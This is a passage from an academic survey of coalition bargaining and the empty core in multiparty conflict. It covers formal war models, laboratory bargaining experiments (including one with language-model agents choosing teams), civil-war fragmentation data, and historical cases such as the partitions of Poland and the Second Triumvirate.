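This result assumes that each state fights for itself. If so, a safe division exists even when the stronger side wins more often than its share of strength implies. Under Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of α, the safe division gives each state a share of the prize proportional to its strength raised to the power α, so no attack pays on average. A safe division also exists when states can pool their strength but their odds of winning match their share of it. If the prize is divided in proportion to strength, two states with a combined 40% of the strength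 would win 40% of the time and already hold 40% of the prize. Only pooling together with odds that favor the stronger side disproportionately can rule out a safe division, as happens with three equal states when α is above 1.

### Alliances that extract concessions without a war

Krainin's model has one round of bargaining, and war matters only as a threat. Two allied states can threaten the third and get a larger share without fighting. Once two states act as one, only two sides remain, so Fearon's argument suggests why the third would give way.

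It remains to explain which two states will ally. Krainin does this with "cooperative stability", which applies to the pattern of alliances as well as the division of the prize. A strong partner strengthens the threat against the outsider but also demands a larger share of the alliance's gains. If a state's payoff within an alliance always falls as its partner becomes stronger, the model predicts balancing, in which weaker states join forces against a stronger one. If the payoff always rises, the model predicts bandwagoning, in which a state sides with the strong.

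Strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with α = 2 illustrate the trade-off. The table shows what the weakest state could expect from allying with each of the other two under two ways of sharing a victory. The figures come from Tullock's formula, not from Krainin, and ignore the cost of fighting.

| Weakest state's partner | Chance of victory | Expected share if allies divide by strength | Expected share if allies divide by their odds against each other |
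|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest state | 84% | 24% | 12% |
| Middle state | 50% | 20% | 15% |

If allies divide the winnings in proportion to strength, the weakest state prefers to ally with the strongest, and the strongest prefers the weakest because it can keep more. If each ally instead gets what it could expect from fighting its partner, the two weaker states prefer each other.

In both cases, two states are each other's first choice, so neither has a reason to leave. The same is true whenever all three states prefer stronger partners, since the two strongest then choose each other, and whenever all three prefer weaker ones. The majority contest has no stable pair because an excluded actor can offer a partner any share, which it cannot do when the partners' strength determines their shares.

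Krainin proves that a stable outcome always exists under his assumptions. The three-state majority contest has an empty core, so either his definition of stability is weaker than the core or his assumptions exclude that contest. His result is therefore consistent with the proof of an empty core, and it shows that peace is possible among three fully informed states even when they can form alliances.

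In *Bargaining, War, and Alliances*, Wagner (2004) also extends the bargaining model to three states that can form coalitions. He concludes that a system can be stable without any balancing. If states balance at all, he argues, they do so to reduce the risk that military strength will shift for outside reasons. Wagner adds that balancing in this sense can make bandwagoning more likely, so the two are not necessarily opposites.

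### When strength changes over time

A safe division may become unsafe when the balance of strength changes. Suppose that α is 2 and any pair that attacks jointly loses the equivalent of 0.12 of the prize. When the strengths are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a core exists because this loss exceeds the threshold of about 0.095. If the two weaker states catch up with the strongest, the threshold rises to 0.133 and the core disappears, even though the loss from attacking is unchanged. The strongest state, which could expect about 60% of the prize in the original settlement, may also prefer to fight before its advantage is gone. The others could prevent this by promising not to use their future strength, but they may be unable to make that promise binding.

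Krainin and Wiseman's *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (2016) models any number of fully informed countries whose military strength changes partly at random and partly through what happens in the model. Krainin's earlier work was limited to three states and a single round of bargaining, and this model removes both limits.

War itself can also cause the shift in strength. Nakao (2020), in *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War*, studies a central state that has separate disputes with a western and an eastern neighbor, which are too far apart to fight each other. If everyone is fully informed and the result on one front has no effect on the other, the central state offers each neighbor exactly what that neighbor could expect from war, and both accept. Each dispute remains a bargain between two states, so the presence of a third does not by itself cause a war.

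Nakao then assumes that a victory in the west frees the central state's army to fight in the east. Suppose that the eastern state would win half the time if it fought now, 20% of the time after a central victory in the west, and 70% of the time after a central defeat. If the central and western states are evenly matched, waiting gives the eastern state an average chance of 45%. Once a western war has begun, the eastern state therefore does better to join immediately than to wait and perhaps face a victorious central state alone. In this version of the model, the western war begins because the central state does not know its western neighbor's costs of fighting, so a lack of information about one neighbor can lead to war with both.

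The same shift can give the central state a reason to start the western war on purpose. On these figures, a quick decision in the west would raise its average chance of winning in the east from 50% to 55%. If the eastern prize is worth 1 and the western war has an even chance of ending before the eastern state is ready, the central state gains by provoking its western neighbor when the two sides' combined cost of that war is below 0.025. The combined cost matters because, under peace, the central state would have kept what both sides saved by not fighting. Nakao links this version to Germany's strategy in 1914, and links Russia's break with Napoleon to the version in which the eastern state joins early.

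An outsider can influence a war without joining it. *Fighting to Be Friends* considers a state that wants the protection of a powerful patron that doubts its loyalty. The state can reassure the patron by making concessions to the patron's allies and hard demands on the patron's rivals. In the model, the patron's uncertainty can cause a war between the state and a rival even if the two belligerents know everything about each other, can divide what they dispute and can keep their promises.

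### Which assumptions leave no safe outcome

Gallop concludes that policies are more dangerous to bargain over than divisible goods, but under the rules of the majority contest, divisible goods are more dangerous. The table shows both sets of rules for three states.

| Who can fight | Divisible good | Policy on a line |
|---|---|---|
| Each state fights for itself, and its odds match its strength | Some division is always safe | Sometimes no policy is safe |
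| Any two states together are certain to beat the third at no cost | No division is safe | The middle state's ideal policy is safe |

In the bottom right cell, the core contains the middle state's ideal point, even though any two states could together impose whatever policy they liked. The middle state would not join a pair to change that policy, because any change would leave it worse off. The other two states want to move the policy in opposite directions, so they cannot agree on a change either. A state acting alone would lose to the other two.

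This protection holds only when there is a single issue. If policy has two dimensions and the three ideal points form a triangle, any two states can both gain by changing a policy that is not on the straight line between their ideal points. A policy in the core would therefore have to lie on all three sides of the triangle, and no point does, so the core is again empty.

The type of prize also affects whether allies need to trust each other. Two states that conquer land together must still agree on how to split it, and either may cheat. Allies fighting over a policy may lose much less if one of them gets its way. In the first example, state 1 loses only 0.2 if state 2 wins and imposes its ideal policy, so the two would have little reason to fight again. Gallop relies on this when he leaves formal alliances out of his main model.

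His assumption that agreements bind also applies only once all three states have accepted a policy. No state can promise beforehand that it will accept instead of attacking. The core test likewise leaves every coalition free to refuse a settlement. In both cases, a guarantee that settlements will last does not help if there is no settlement that everyone would accept.

Whether any policy is safe from attack can depend on what outsiders do, even when the prize, strengths and costs stay the same. In the first example, no policy is safe if states 1 and 3 can each choose an opponent and fight it alone. If the outsider always joins, every policy from 0.54 to 0.74 is safe from attacks by single states. A policy of 0.64 would even be safe from pairs that pooled their strength, as long as their odds matched their combined strength, because no pair could make both its members better off.

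Different assumptions about outsiders also explain much of the disagreement between Gallop and Ray about divisible goods. Gallop notes that Ray's *Remarks on the Initiation of Costly Conflict* (2009), an early version of *Multiple Threats to Peace*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In Ray's model, five equal groups cannot all be satisfied, because each would fight harder than the single opposing side formed by everyone else. In Gallop's model, strength is fixed and the attacker's opponents also fight each other. Each of five equal states would expect only a fifth of the prize from a general war, minus its costs, so an equal split would satisfy them all.

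Ray and Gallop reach opposite findings about shared benefits for a different reason. In the case where Ray finds that public goods favor peace, money can compensate people who do not get the good they want, and everyone outside the attacking group can organize around a good of their own. Gallop's states have neither advantage, because they cannot pay each other and each wants a different policy. Neither model therefore shows that divisible goods are generally more dangerous than public policies, or the reverse.

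### Groups formed to deter an attacker

Melin's (2022) master's thesis, *Core Formation in Asymmetric Deterring Groups*, models states that cooperate for defense by each promising some amount of retaliation against an outside attacker. The more retaliation they promise in total, the less likely an attack becomes, which benefits every member. But if an attack does happen, members who promised more bear a greater burden. In this model, a group of four or more identical members always has an empty core.

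Members leave because they can still benefit from the others' deterrence. Suppose an attack would do damage of 8.8 to the whole group and the group's capacity to retaliate is 0.8 on Melin's scale, both divided equally among four members. By Melin's formulas, each member has an expected loss of about 0.52 under full cooperation. A member that leaves expects to lose only 0.41, because it promises less retaliation itself while the other three continue to deter the attacker. If the same totals are divided among three members, leaving is slightly worse than staying (a loss of 0.703 rather than 0.697).

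These figures assume that the remaining members stay together. If one departure led all four to act alone, each would expect to lose about 1.20, so none would want to leave first. As in Ray's model, the core is empty because a member that breaks away can rely on the others to stay united. The members never fight one another here, so an empty core means weaker deterrence, not war within the group.

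A dominant member can make the group stable again. In one of Melin's examples, a single member has eight-ninths of the group's capacity to retaliate and would suffer eight-ninths of the damage from an attack. A core then exists however many smaller members share the rest, provided each one's capacity is proportional to the damage it would suffer. When the largest member has only half the capacity and would suffer only half the damage, the condition Melin uses to guarantee a core narrowly fails.

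## Laboratory experiments with people and with language-model agents

Even when the core is empty, people may not notice that a coalition could do better, or may choose not to act on it. Economists have studied how people behave in laboratory games where three participants bargain over money and two can shut out the third.

### Pairs that exclude the third player

In *Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2021), three players could divide 300 points if all of them agreed, or two could divide 260 and leave the third with nothing. An equal split would give each player 130 points in a pair but 100 in a group of three. The core is empty, and a stable division would exist only if a pair could divide no more than 200 points.

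In each round, the computer chose one player at random to make an offer to one or both of the others. If anyone refused, one of the other two players made the next offer. The round ended once everyone included in an offer had accepted it. The 108 subjects each played 20 rounds, in a new group every time. Half of them played a second version in which every player received an extra 100 points whatever happened, so that an excluded player still earned something. The bonus does not affect what any coalition can gain by breaking away.

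Of the 720 groups, 623 (87%) ended with a pair, 96 reached a three-way agreement and one ran out of time.

| | Excluded player gets 0 | Excluded player gets 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that ended with a pair | 78% | 95% |
| The same, rounds 1–5 | 60% | 82% |
| The same, rounds 16–20 | 94% | 100% |
| Opening offers to one player that failed | 22% | 17% |
| Opening offers to both players that failed | 38% | 65% |

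Each pair gave up the 40 extra points that a three-way deal would have brought. In the version without the bonus, the groups lost about 10% of all available points this way. Exclusion was more common when the excluded player kept 100 points, perhaps because the other two felt less guilty.

Pairs also learned to share equally. Without the bonus, few of the pairs that formed in the first round split equally, but more than 80% of those in the last round did. With the bonus, the share rose from just over half to 100%.

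These equal pairs resemble the classic stable set, but the standard theory does not predict that players will give up 40 points. Two players with 130 each could bring in the third, give it a few points and share the rest of the 40. The symmetric stable set for this game therefore gives two players between 130 and 150 points each and the third whatever remains, up to 40.

Funaki and colleagues explain the difference by adding a cost of negotiating with a third person. If that cost is at least 40 points, including the third player brings no gain. But they did not measure it, and bargaining in the experiment took only time and effort. The risk of exclusion may have mattered more. A player who proposed a three-way deal was more likely to be refused, and the other two could then form a pair. Funaki and colleagues similarly argue that a fair-minded player grouped with two selfish ones will end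 up alone.

### Games with and without a core

Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, compared five games that had a core with five that did not. Their 360 subjects, all students at Waseda University in Tokyo, could make offers at any time during a five-minute round. The three players, A, B and C, could divide 120 points if they all agreed. The amount each pair could get varied from game to game, but A and B were always the most valuable pair.

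All three players agreed in 285 of 600 groups (48%) when the core was non-empty, but in only 82 of 600 (14%) when it was empty. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the core, because in four of the five games with an empty core, A and B could get the full 120 points by themselves and had nothing to gain by including C. Shinoda and Funaki acknowledge this problem.

Two of the games allow a fairer comparison. In both, A and B could get 100 points together, and A and C could get 90. In one game B and C could get 70, which made the core empty. In the other they could get 50, which left a single division in the core (70 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C). All three players agreed in 26 of 120 groups in the game with an empty core and in 31 of 120 groups in the other. Only one of those 31 groups chose the core division.

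Three-way agreement became much more common when pairs had less to gain by breaking away. In the game with the largest core, where the pairs could get only 70, 50 and 30, all three players agreed in 109 of 120 groups. People therefore seem to care less about whether the core is empty or tiny than about how much a pair can gain by leaving out the third player.

Some groups settled on divisions that a pair could have overturned. Leaving aside the game with the largest core, 79 of the 258 three-way agreements were equal splits, although A and B could always have earned more without C. To avoid exclusion, C often gave A so much that B and C would both have done better by forming a pair and sharing equally. But B and C rarely formed a pair, apparently because players didn't take it seriously as the least valuable pair. People may not consider every coalition, even though the definition of the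 core counts them all equally.

In 1987, Reinhard Selten proposed a theory that gives special weight to equal splits within each possible coalition. According to Shinoda and Funaki, its predictions matched the results of an experiment that Murnighan and Roth had published in 1977. Fairness can also limit what a powerful player gets. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) studied bargaining between a "monopolist" and two other players. Stronger players earned more only when there was a credible threat to exclude one of the other two, and even then payoffs were more equal than the nucleolus predicts.

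### How often coalitions change

In the experiments of Funaki and colleagues and of Shinoda and Funaki, a deal ended the round, so nobody could overturn it. Tremewan and Vanberg (2015), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, let players change coalitions as often as they liked. Three players divided 12 points per second by majority rule. Whenever two of them selected the same division, the computer gave all three their shares until one of the two changed their selection. The clock ran only while two players agreed, and each game ended after 30 seconds of agreement, so delay did not reduce the total points available.

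The 72 subjects each played 20 games. The table shows the results for the last ten.

| Division | Share of time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Two players get 6 each | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Two players share unequally | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| All three get 4 each | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| All three get something, but not equally | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

These averages imply about 15 agreements in each 30-second game. One player was getting nothing about two-thirds of the time.

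Many of the changes followed the cycle that theorists use to illustrate an empty core. When an equal pair broke up or changed its division, the excluded player formed a new pair with one of the partners 58% of the time. When an unequal pair changed, the most common result (38%) was a new pair between the excluded player and the partner who had been getting less. In the last ten games, 87% of offers and 78% of acceptances gave the player making them at least as much as before.

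Tremewan and Vanberg used the observed pattern of changes to estimate what players would earn over the following seconds. Taking the larger payment was still almost always the better choice, so players had little reason to turn down tempting offers, which Nisan's explanation of stable sets requires them to do. Inexperienced players showed some signs of loyalty to partners who had passed up better offers, but this faded with practice.

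The equal three-way split was nevertheless the most durable division, with an 86% chance of lasting another second, compared with 52% for an equal split between two players. It lasted even though any two players could immediately have raised their payoffs from 4 points each to 6. Players who scored higher on a personality measure of agreeableness chose this split more often, as did those who described themselves as unwilling to take risks. Both fairness and fear of exclusion may therefore help to sustain a division that is unstable in theory.

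### A model of adjusting demands

Montero and Possajennikov (2022), in *"Greedy" Demand Adjustment in Cooperative Games*, offer a theory of how players might arrive at equal pairs without looking ahead. Each player demands an amount for joining a coalition. At each step, one player chosen at random finds the coalition that would leave it the most after the other members receive what they demand, and changes its own demand to that amount.

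Suppose three players in a majority contest demand 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 of the prize. Player 1 can get at most 0.6, by joining player 3, so it lowers its demand to 0.6. Player 2 can also get 0.6 by joining player 3, so it raises its demand to 0.6. Player 3 cannot get more than 0.4 by joining either of them, so the demands stay at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4.

Players 1 and 2 now both depend on player 3, who could ask for more. Montero and Possajennikov therefore assume that players occasionally demand more than anyone will currently accept. If player 3 demands 0.5, players 1 and 2 have to lower their demands to 0.5. Once all three demand 0.5, a player who tries 0.6 gains nothing, because the other two can form a pair without that player. As such attempts become rarer, the players each demand half the prize almost all the time, so any pair can reach a deal but all three together cannot.

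The model also applies when the pairs have different values. If the core of a three-player game is empty, player 1's long-run demand is

½ [v(12) + v(13) − v(23)],

and the other players' demands follow the same pattern. These are the outside options in Moldovanu's bargaining game. If the core is not empty, the demands settle in the core instead.

For the game with 300 points, the formula gives each player a demand of 130, exactly what each partner in an equal pair received. The formula is less accurate when the players are unequal. In one of Shinoda and Funaki's games without a core, A and B could get 120 points together, A and C could get 100, and B and C only 30. The model predicts that A will demand 95 points, which is 79% of the total with B and 95% of the total with C. Across the whole experiment, A's average share was between 50% and 70% in pairs with B and usually between 60% and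 80% in pairs with C. The model also assumes that players care only about their own payoffs, so it gives them no reason to accept an equal three-way split.

The approach extends to some larger contests. Suppose that one player has two votes, three others have one vote each, and three votes are enough to win. The strong player will demand 2/3 of the prize and each weak player 1/3. The strong player can then win with any one partner, or the three weak players can win together. In other contests, particularly some in which the strong players can win by themselves, many sets of demands pass the model's test, so the prediction is less precise.

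### Allies who must divide what they win

The bargaining experiments enforced every deal, but partners in a war may turn on each other after a victory. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) studied this problem in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* by having players A and B fight player C for a prize worth 450. All three bought effort, and each side's chance of winning was its share of the total effort. If A and B won, each chose either to split the prize equally or to fight the other for all of it. If only one chose to fight, the fight had a 90% chance of going ahead.

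Players who care only about money should never choose this second fight. In equilibrium, each would spend 112.5 on it, so together they would waste half the prize. Each would then expect to net only 112.5, compared with 225 from an equal split.

Some of the victorious allies fought anyway. Fights were more likely when the peaceful split was unequal although the two partners were equally strong. The partner with the smaller share would start a fight even if it could expect to earn less by fighting. Fights were also more likely when one partner had contributed much more than the other to the joint victory. In one version of the experiment, A and B had to announce beforehand whether they intended to share peacefully. Most said they did, but the announcements didn't make fights less common.

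When the split was unequal, players expected more internal conflict and put less effort into defeating C. In equilibrium, A and B spend 50 between them and win a third of the time if they expect to share peacefully. If they are certain they will fight each other afterwards, they spend only 18 and win a fifth of the time. Mistrust therefore lowers what a pair can expect from attacking as well as what each partner can keep after winning.

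Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, examined whether players want allies. A and B could form an alliance against C or fight separately. In theory, their combined expected earnings are the same either way, because each ally leaves some of the effort to the other. Players nevertheless formed alliances often, even when they had to pay to join one. Those who put in the most effort preferred to fight alone, since their partners would otherwise take advantage of them. Alliances that players chose put in significantly more effort than those the experimenters imposed. The players' willingness to ally conflicts with Esteban and Sákovics's prediction, though in that model the allies must fight each other after winning.

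### Language-model agents that choose teams

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, had six language-model agents form teams to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In the main experiment, two agents used GPT-4, two used Claude 3 Opus and two used Llama 3 70B. These models date from 2024 and are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

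The experiment consisted of 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods of choosing teams. In a typical episode, the agents saw the current teams, and each chose whether to stay or move. Only one agent could move in each round. The episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds.

Guo and colleagues counted an outcome as stable if no single agent preferred to join another team or work alone. The agents reached a stable outcome in 42% of episodes when simply asked about their preferences, 58% when asked to reason step by step, and 73% when asked to compare the teams' skills, coordination costs and their own expected share. Random assignment produced a stable outcome 28% of the time.

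This test differs from the core because it considers moves by one agent at a time and ignores whether the new team would accept the agent. An outcome can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose three equal actors contest a prize under majority rule and every coalition must share equally. If all three form one coalition, none would gain by leaving alone, so the outcome passes Guo and colleagues' test. But it fails the core test because any two could leave together and raise their shares from a third to a half. If two actors form a pair, the outcome fails Guo and colleagues' test because the third would like to join. But it passes the core test because no coalition could make all its members better off.

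The agents' task also gave them little reason to form coalitions. Guo and colleagues calculate a team's value by taking the best score among its members in each skill and subtracting a coordination penalty that rises steeply with team size. They then divide that value equally among the members. Under their formula and skill scores, every agent would receive at least 0.51 alone and at most 0.20 in any team. Having all six agents work alone would therefore be stable under both tests, so the experiment does not show how language models behave when the core is empty.

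The results mainly show how consistently the models answered questions about their preferences. In Guo and colleagues' study, agents asked to compare the same teams again gave the same answer 64% of the time with the simple question and 86% with the most detailed prompt, which also produced the most stable outcomes. In one unstable episode, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same team because its answers kept changing. Tremewan and Vanberg's human players also changed partners often, but usually because someone had made them a better offer.

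### Small stakes, imposed rules and no permanent elimination

The stakes in these experiments were small. Funaki and colleagues paid subjects for their average score over 20 rounds, at 10 points per euro. A player who formed an equal pair instead of accepting an equal three-way split therefore earned an extra 15 cents that round. Tremewan and Vanberg offered more, with 36 euros for each group to divide in one randomly chosen game. People with much more at stake might search harder for profitable coalitions, but they might also be more afraid of ending up alone.

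The rules of bargaining can matter as much as the coalition values. John Nash and colleagues had earlier used the same ten games as Shinoda and Funaki, and nearly all their groups reached a three-way agreement, even though half the games had no core. Their players elected one member to divide the points and could not reject the division. The groups also stayed together throughout the experiment, so players could punish someone for earlier selfishness. Shinoda and Funaki attribute the different results mainly to the bargaining rules. When they kept their own groups together, three-way agreements became noticeably more common only if the players could also send each other messages. Armed actors have no experimenter to set the bargaining rules or enforce an agreement.

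Exclusion was also temporary. A player left out of a pair started the next round with the same bargaining power, and in Tremewan and Vanberg's game could return within seconds by making a better offer. An actor destroyed in a war cannot return, which may stop the cycle of changing coalitions and leave the victors to face each other. The prospect of destruction could also change how people choose partners. Pairs were more willing to exclude someone who would still receive 100 points, so they might hesitate to destroy a third party completely. But a potential victim would have much more reason to resist than an excluded player in the experiments, who could make counteroffers but not fight back.

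## The record of wars, partitions and power struggles among several parties

Disputes among three or more states have turned into wars far more often than disputes between two. Gallop reports that about 15% of militarized disputes, in which states threaten or use force, became wars when more than two states took part. The figure was about 10% with exactly three states and 2% with two.

These figures do not show that extra parties cause wars. A war between two states can draw in a third, so the number of participants is partly a result of the war. *Multiparty Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816–1992* (Petersen, Vasquez and Wang, 2004) addresses this problem by counting only the states involved before war broke out. Ten wars that began between two states and grew later therefore count as two-party disputes.

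| States counted | Two-party disputes that became wars | Larger disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| All that ever took part | 49 of 1,393 (3.5%) | 42 of 270 (15.6%) |
| Only those involved before the war | 59 of 1,403 (4.2%) | 32 of 260 (12.3%) |

With this correction, larger disputes were about three times as likely to become wars, instead of more than four times.

Some of the remaining difference may exist because serious disputes attract outsiders before any war begins. Corbetta and Dixon (2005), in *Danger Beyond Dyads*, examined disputes between 314 pairs of states from 1946 to 2001 and found that outside parties took sides 1,809 times. These interventions clustered around particular conflicts, with a peak of 117 in 1968, during the Vietnam War, and were not more numerous in years with more disputes. Major powers also tended to draw one another in. If the features that attract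 outsiders also make war more likely, larger disputes would end in war more often even if the extra parties made no difference.

Alliances also complicate the comparison. *Alliances as a necessary condition of multiparty wars* (2016) finds that between 1816 and 2007 wars almost never grew beyond two parties unless some of the states were allied. Two firm allies facing a common enemy are in effect one side, and a contest between two sides has a non-empty core, but the dispute data still count the allies as separate parties.

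The data also miss many peaceful outcomes. Only 413 of the interventions that Corbetta and Dixon found were military, and the usual records leave out the rest. A dispute may therefore appear to have only two parties when a third state took sides without fighting. The records omit disputes that three states settle before anyone threatens force.

The subject of a dispute matters about as much as the number of parties. In Petersen and colleagues' estimates, the chance of war over territory was 21% with three or more parties and 7% with two. For other issues, it was 9% and 3%. Extra parties roughly tripled the risk in both cases. Gallop's model implies that they should raise the risk in disputes over policy but not over a divisible good, while the majority contest implies that they should raise it over a divisible good but not over a single policy issue. The estimates support neither contrast,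 although territory is not always easy to divide and many policy disputes involve more than one issue.

### How long civil wars last

Divisions among rebels seem to make civil wars both more likely and longer. Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham (2013), in *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, used annual data on self-determination movements and found that more divided ones were much more likely to end up in a civil war.

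In *Barriers to Peace in Civil War* (2011), the political scientist David Cunningham studies the length of more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War. He counts the "veto players" in each, meaning parties with their own goals, a cohesive organization and enough military strength to continue the war alone. He finds that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. Wars with more veto players also cause more casualties, and the peace that follows them is shorter.

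Cunningham's veto players can each keep a war going, so every additional one makes peace harder to reach. They differ from the veto actors of the core, whose presence makes a stable division possible.

He compares Rwanda, where two combatants began negotiating early, with Burundi, where talks began only after years of war and then took a decade to include all the significant rebel groups. The two sides in Rwanda could judge each other's strength from the fighting, and they signed an agreement in 1993. Having fewer parties made a deal easier to reach, but this one collapsed when genocide began the following year.

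In an earlier article, *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), Cunningham gives several reasons why wars with more parties last longer. Fewer agreements are acceptable to everyone, and alliances shift, as one would expect if the core were empty. But the parties also know less about one another and have more reason to hold out for better terms, and these two problems can prolong a war even if a safe division exists.

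Wars between a government and a single rebel group can also be long. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009) argue in *It Takes Two* that this can happen when the rebels are weak but can operate in remote areas where the government cannot defeat them. Two rivals have a non-empty core whenever fighting causes losses, so a long war does not prove that the core is empty.

Walter (2019) reports in *Explaining the number of rebel groups in civil wars* that about half of all civil wars since 1946 have involved several rebel groups. She finds that more groups form when more people are discontented and when rebels stand to lose less by fighting, for example because the government's army is small. Those conditions could make a war hard to end even if all the rebels belonged to one organization. *Blocking Resolution* finds that civil wars also last substantially longer when foreign states intervene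 with goals of their own, and suggests that this is partly because those states suffer less from continued fighting.

*Combatant Fragmentation and the Dynamics of Civil Wars* (Findley and Rudloff, 2012) found in computer simulations that wars did not always last longer when combatants split, and that such wars often ended in negotiated agreements.

Arı and Gizelis, in *Civil Conflict Fragmentation and the Effectiveness of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, object that counting rebel groups treats a tiny splinter group like a major army, so they built an index that accounts for each group's relative size. From 1990 to 2013, fighting lasted longer in more fragmented conflicts if the United Nations was not involved, but peacekeepers reduced this effect. In African conflicts from 1992 to 2011, fragmentation was followed by more battle deaths the next month only where no UN troops were present.

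Peacekeepers could have this effect by making promises more credible or by making attacks less worthwhile. Making attacks less worthwhile could restore a core, but credible promises could end a war in which the core had never been empty. The UN chooses where to send troops, but studies suggest that it tends to choose difficult cases, so this selection probably does not explain why fragmented conflicts went better with peacekeepers.

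### Changing sides in civil wars

The political scientist Fotini Christia, in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), provides more direct evidence that coalitions are unstable. She examined 53 civil wars that had several parties and at least 1,000 battle deaths. Alliances changed at least once in 45 of them (85%) and three or more times in 27 (51%), with an average of about one change every three years. Nearly half of the original groups in the average war split or suffered an internal takeover.

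In Afghanistan between 1992 and 1998, the Uzbek general Abdul Rashid Dostum allied with the Tajik commander Ahmad Shah Massoud and later fought him. The Hazara leader Abdul Ali Mazari fought against the Pashtun leader Gulbuddin Hekmatyar before fighting alongside him. Christia argues that leaders choose allies by relative power and then justify the choice on ethnic or religious grounds. Each group wants to belong to a coalition just large enough to win, so that it shares the spoils with as few partners as possible.

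A group also fears winning as the weaker partner in a coalition, because nobody can force the stronger partner to share power afterwards. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, this fear can stop a coalition from attacking and so keep the peace. In Christia's account, the war has already begun, and the weaker partner prolongs it by changing sides before its coalition can win. She expects groups to change sides more often when they are about equal in power. Likewise, in the core calculations, it usually takes larger losses from fighting to deter a pair of equal actors than a pair of unequal ones.

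Her counts cover only wars already under way among several parties, so they cannot show whether three groups are more likely than two to start fighting. A group may change sides because it fears betrayal or expects defeat, rather than because another group offered a better division of the prize.

In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013), reviewers of Christia's book praise her research but doubt that relative power explains as much as she claims. Costantino Pischedda points to Bosnia, where Muslims and Croats fought each other in 1993 and 1994 although the Serbs were stronger than either. Christia explains this fighting by the balance of power within each region, but Pischedda objects that she does not say when regional balances should matter more than the national one. He attributes the later reconciliation between Muslims and Croats to American pressure.

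Pischedda also lists rebel groups that fought each other while fighting a far stronger government. In Algeria, the National Liberation Front had at most 20,000 regular troops against the 400,000 France had deployed, yet it destroyed a rival movement. He suggests that such groups may fight for control of the rebellion, especially if the winner can absorb the loser's supporters.

Zachariah Mampilly noted that Christia's sample omits the long war in southern Sudan, which had many splits and changes of alliance. He also doubted that leaders can bring all their followers with them when they change sides. When the commander Karuna broke with the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka in 2004, many of his fighters deserted him or stayed loyal to the Tigers. A new coalition may therefore be weaker than its members' combined strength before the switch, and so less able to overturn a settlement.

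A later study, *Who Joins and Who Fights?* (Steinwand and Metternich 2020), models informal coalitions among armed groups. In the model, groups weigh the benefits of pooling resources against the difficulty of dividing the spoils if they win. The data give the model considerable support.

### The partitions of Poland

Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland in three stages without fighting each other over it. Gallop mentions the partition as a dispute that his policy model cannot represent, because each power wanted the largest possible share of a divisible good. The partition looks more like the majority contest.

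The first partition of Poland, in 1772, helped prevent a war among Russia, Austria and Prussia. Russia was defeating the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was threatening to resist Russia's gains. Frederick II of Prussia, who was allied with Russia, did not want to be drawn in. Instead of fighting, all three took land from Poland.

Coalitions then changed repeatedly. Prussia allied with Poland in 1790 but did not help when Russia invaded two years later. In 1793 Prussia and Russia partitioned Poland a second time, while Austria was at war with France and received nothing. In January 1795, without consulting Prussia, Austria and Russia agreed on how to divide the rest of Poland and promised to help each other if Prussia attacked. Prussia accepted its share that October and gave up Kraków, which its troops had occupied.

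Within two years, two different pairs of powers had each imposed terms on the remaining power. Both times the excluded power gave way without a fight, much as in Krainin's model.

Overturning a partition of Poland by force would have meant a war between great powers. Austria, Russia and France had together failed to crush Prussia in the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), so two of the partitioning powers could not count on defeating the third. Even if victory were certain, the two could easily have lost more in the war than the third of the Polish provinces' value they stood to gain, and losses that large would have made an equal division stable.

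Nobody observed what each coalition could have gained by fighting. The three powers could also have stayed at peace with an empty core if the excluded power always preferred conceding to fighting. The case therefore shows that three armed powers can divide a prize peacefully, but not whether any of the divisions was in the core.

Fear of being partitioned next probably did little to hold the partners back. Each had a large army, and gaining some Polish land did not make any of them strong enough to destroy the others. Poland had much more to fear, but it was too weak to stop them and could not rely on Prussia's promise to help. Napoleon, an outsider, eventually overturned the final division. He defeated Prussia and in 1807 turned most of its Polish land into the Duchy of Warsaw, while Russia took the district of Białystok from Prussia, its defeated ally.

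### The Second Triumvirate

Mark Antony, Octavian and Lepidus took joint control of Rome in 43 BC. Polborn and Polborn use this alliance as an example of a coalition that removes its members one by one. Lepidus was the weakest, and Antony and Octavian appeared about equally strong. Octavian removed Lepidus from power in 36 BC while Antony did not intervene, and later defeated Antony.

Antony and Lepidus together might have been able to stop Octavian, but they soon lost the chance. After Lepidus and Octavian took Sicily from Sextus Pompey, a rival commander, Lepidus claimed the island for himself. He had more than twenty legions, but his soldiers deserted to Octavian with little fighting. Anyone judging by the number of legions would have greatly overestimated both his strength and the difficulty of removing him.

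Antony was fighting the Parthian Empire at the time, so his failure to intervene does not show that he felt safe. He and Octavian had already come close to war in 40 BC, when their soldiers' reluctance to fight helped force a settlement. Antony also gained little from the fall of Lepidus, because Octavian took over Lepidus's legions and provinces. Octavian acted alone, rather than as part of a blocking coalition with Antony in which both gained.

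An empty core cannot explain the last war, which Octavian won at Actium in 31 BC, because only two main rivals remained by then. Fearon's explanations for war between two rivals fit better, especially the rivals' inability to commit to a lasting settlement.

### The Soviet leadership after 1924

When Lenin died in 1924, seven men shared power in the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. If power had depended only on their votes, any four could have outvoted the other three. Nobody would have had a veto, and a stable division of power would have required a penalty of 3/7 of the prize for breaking it.

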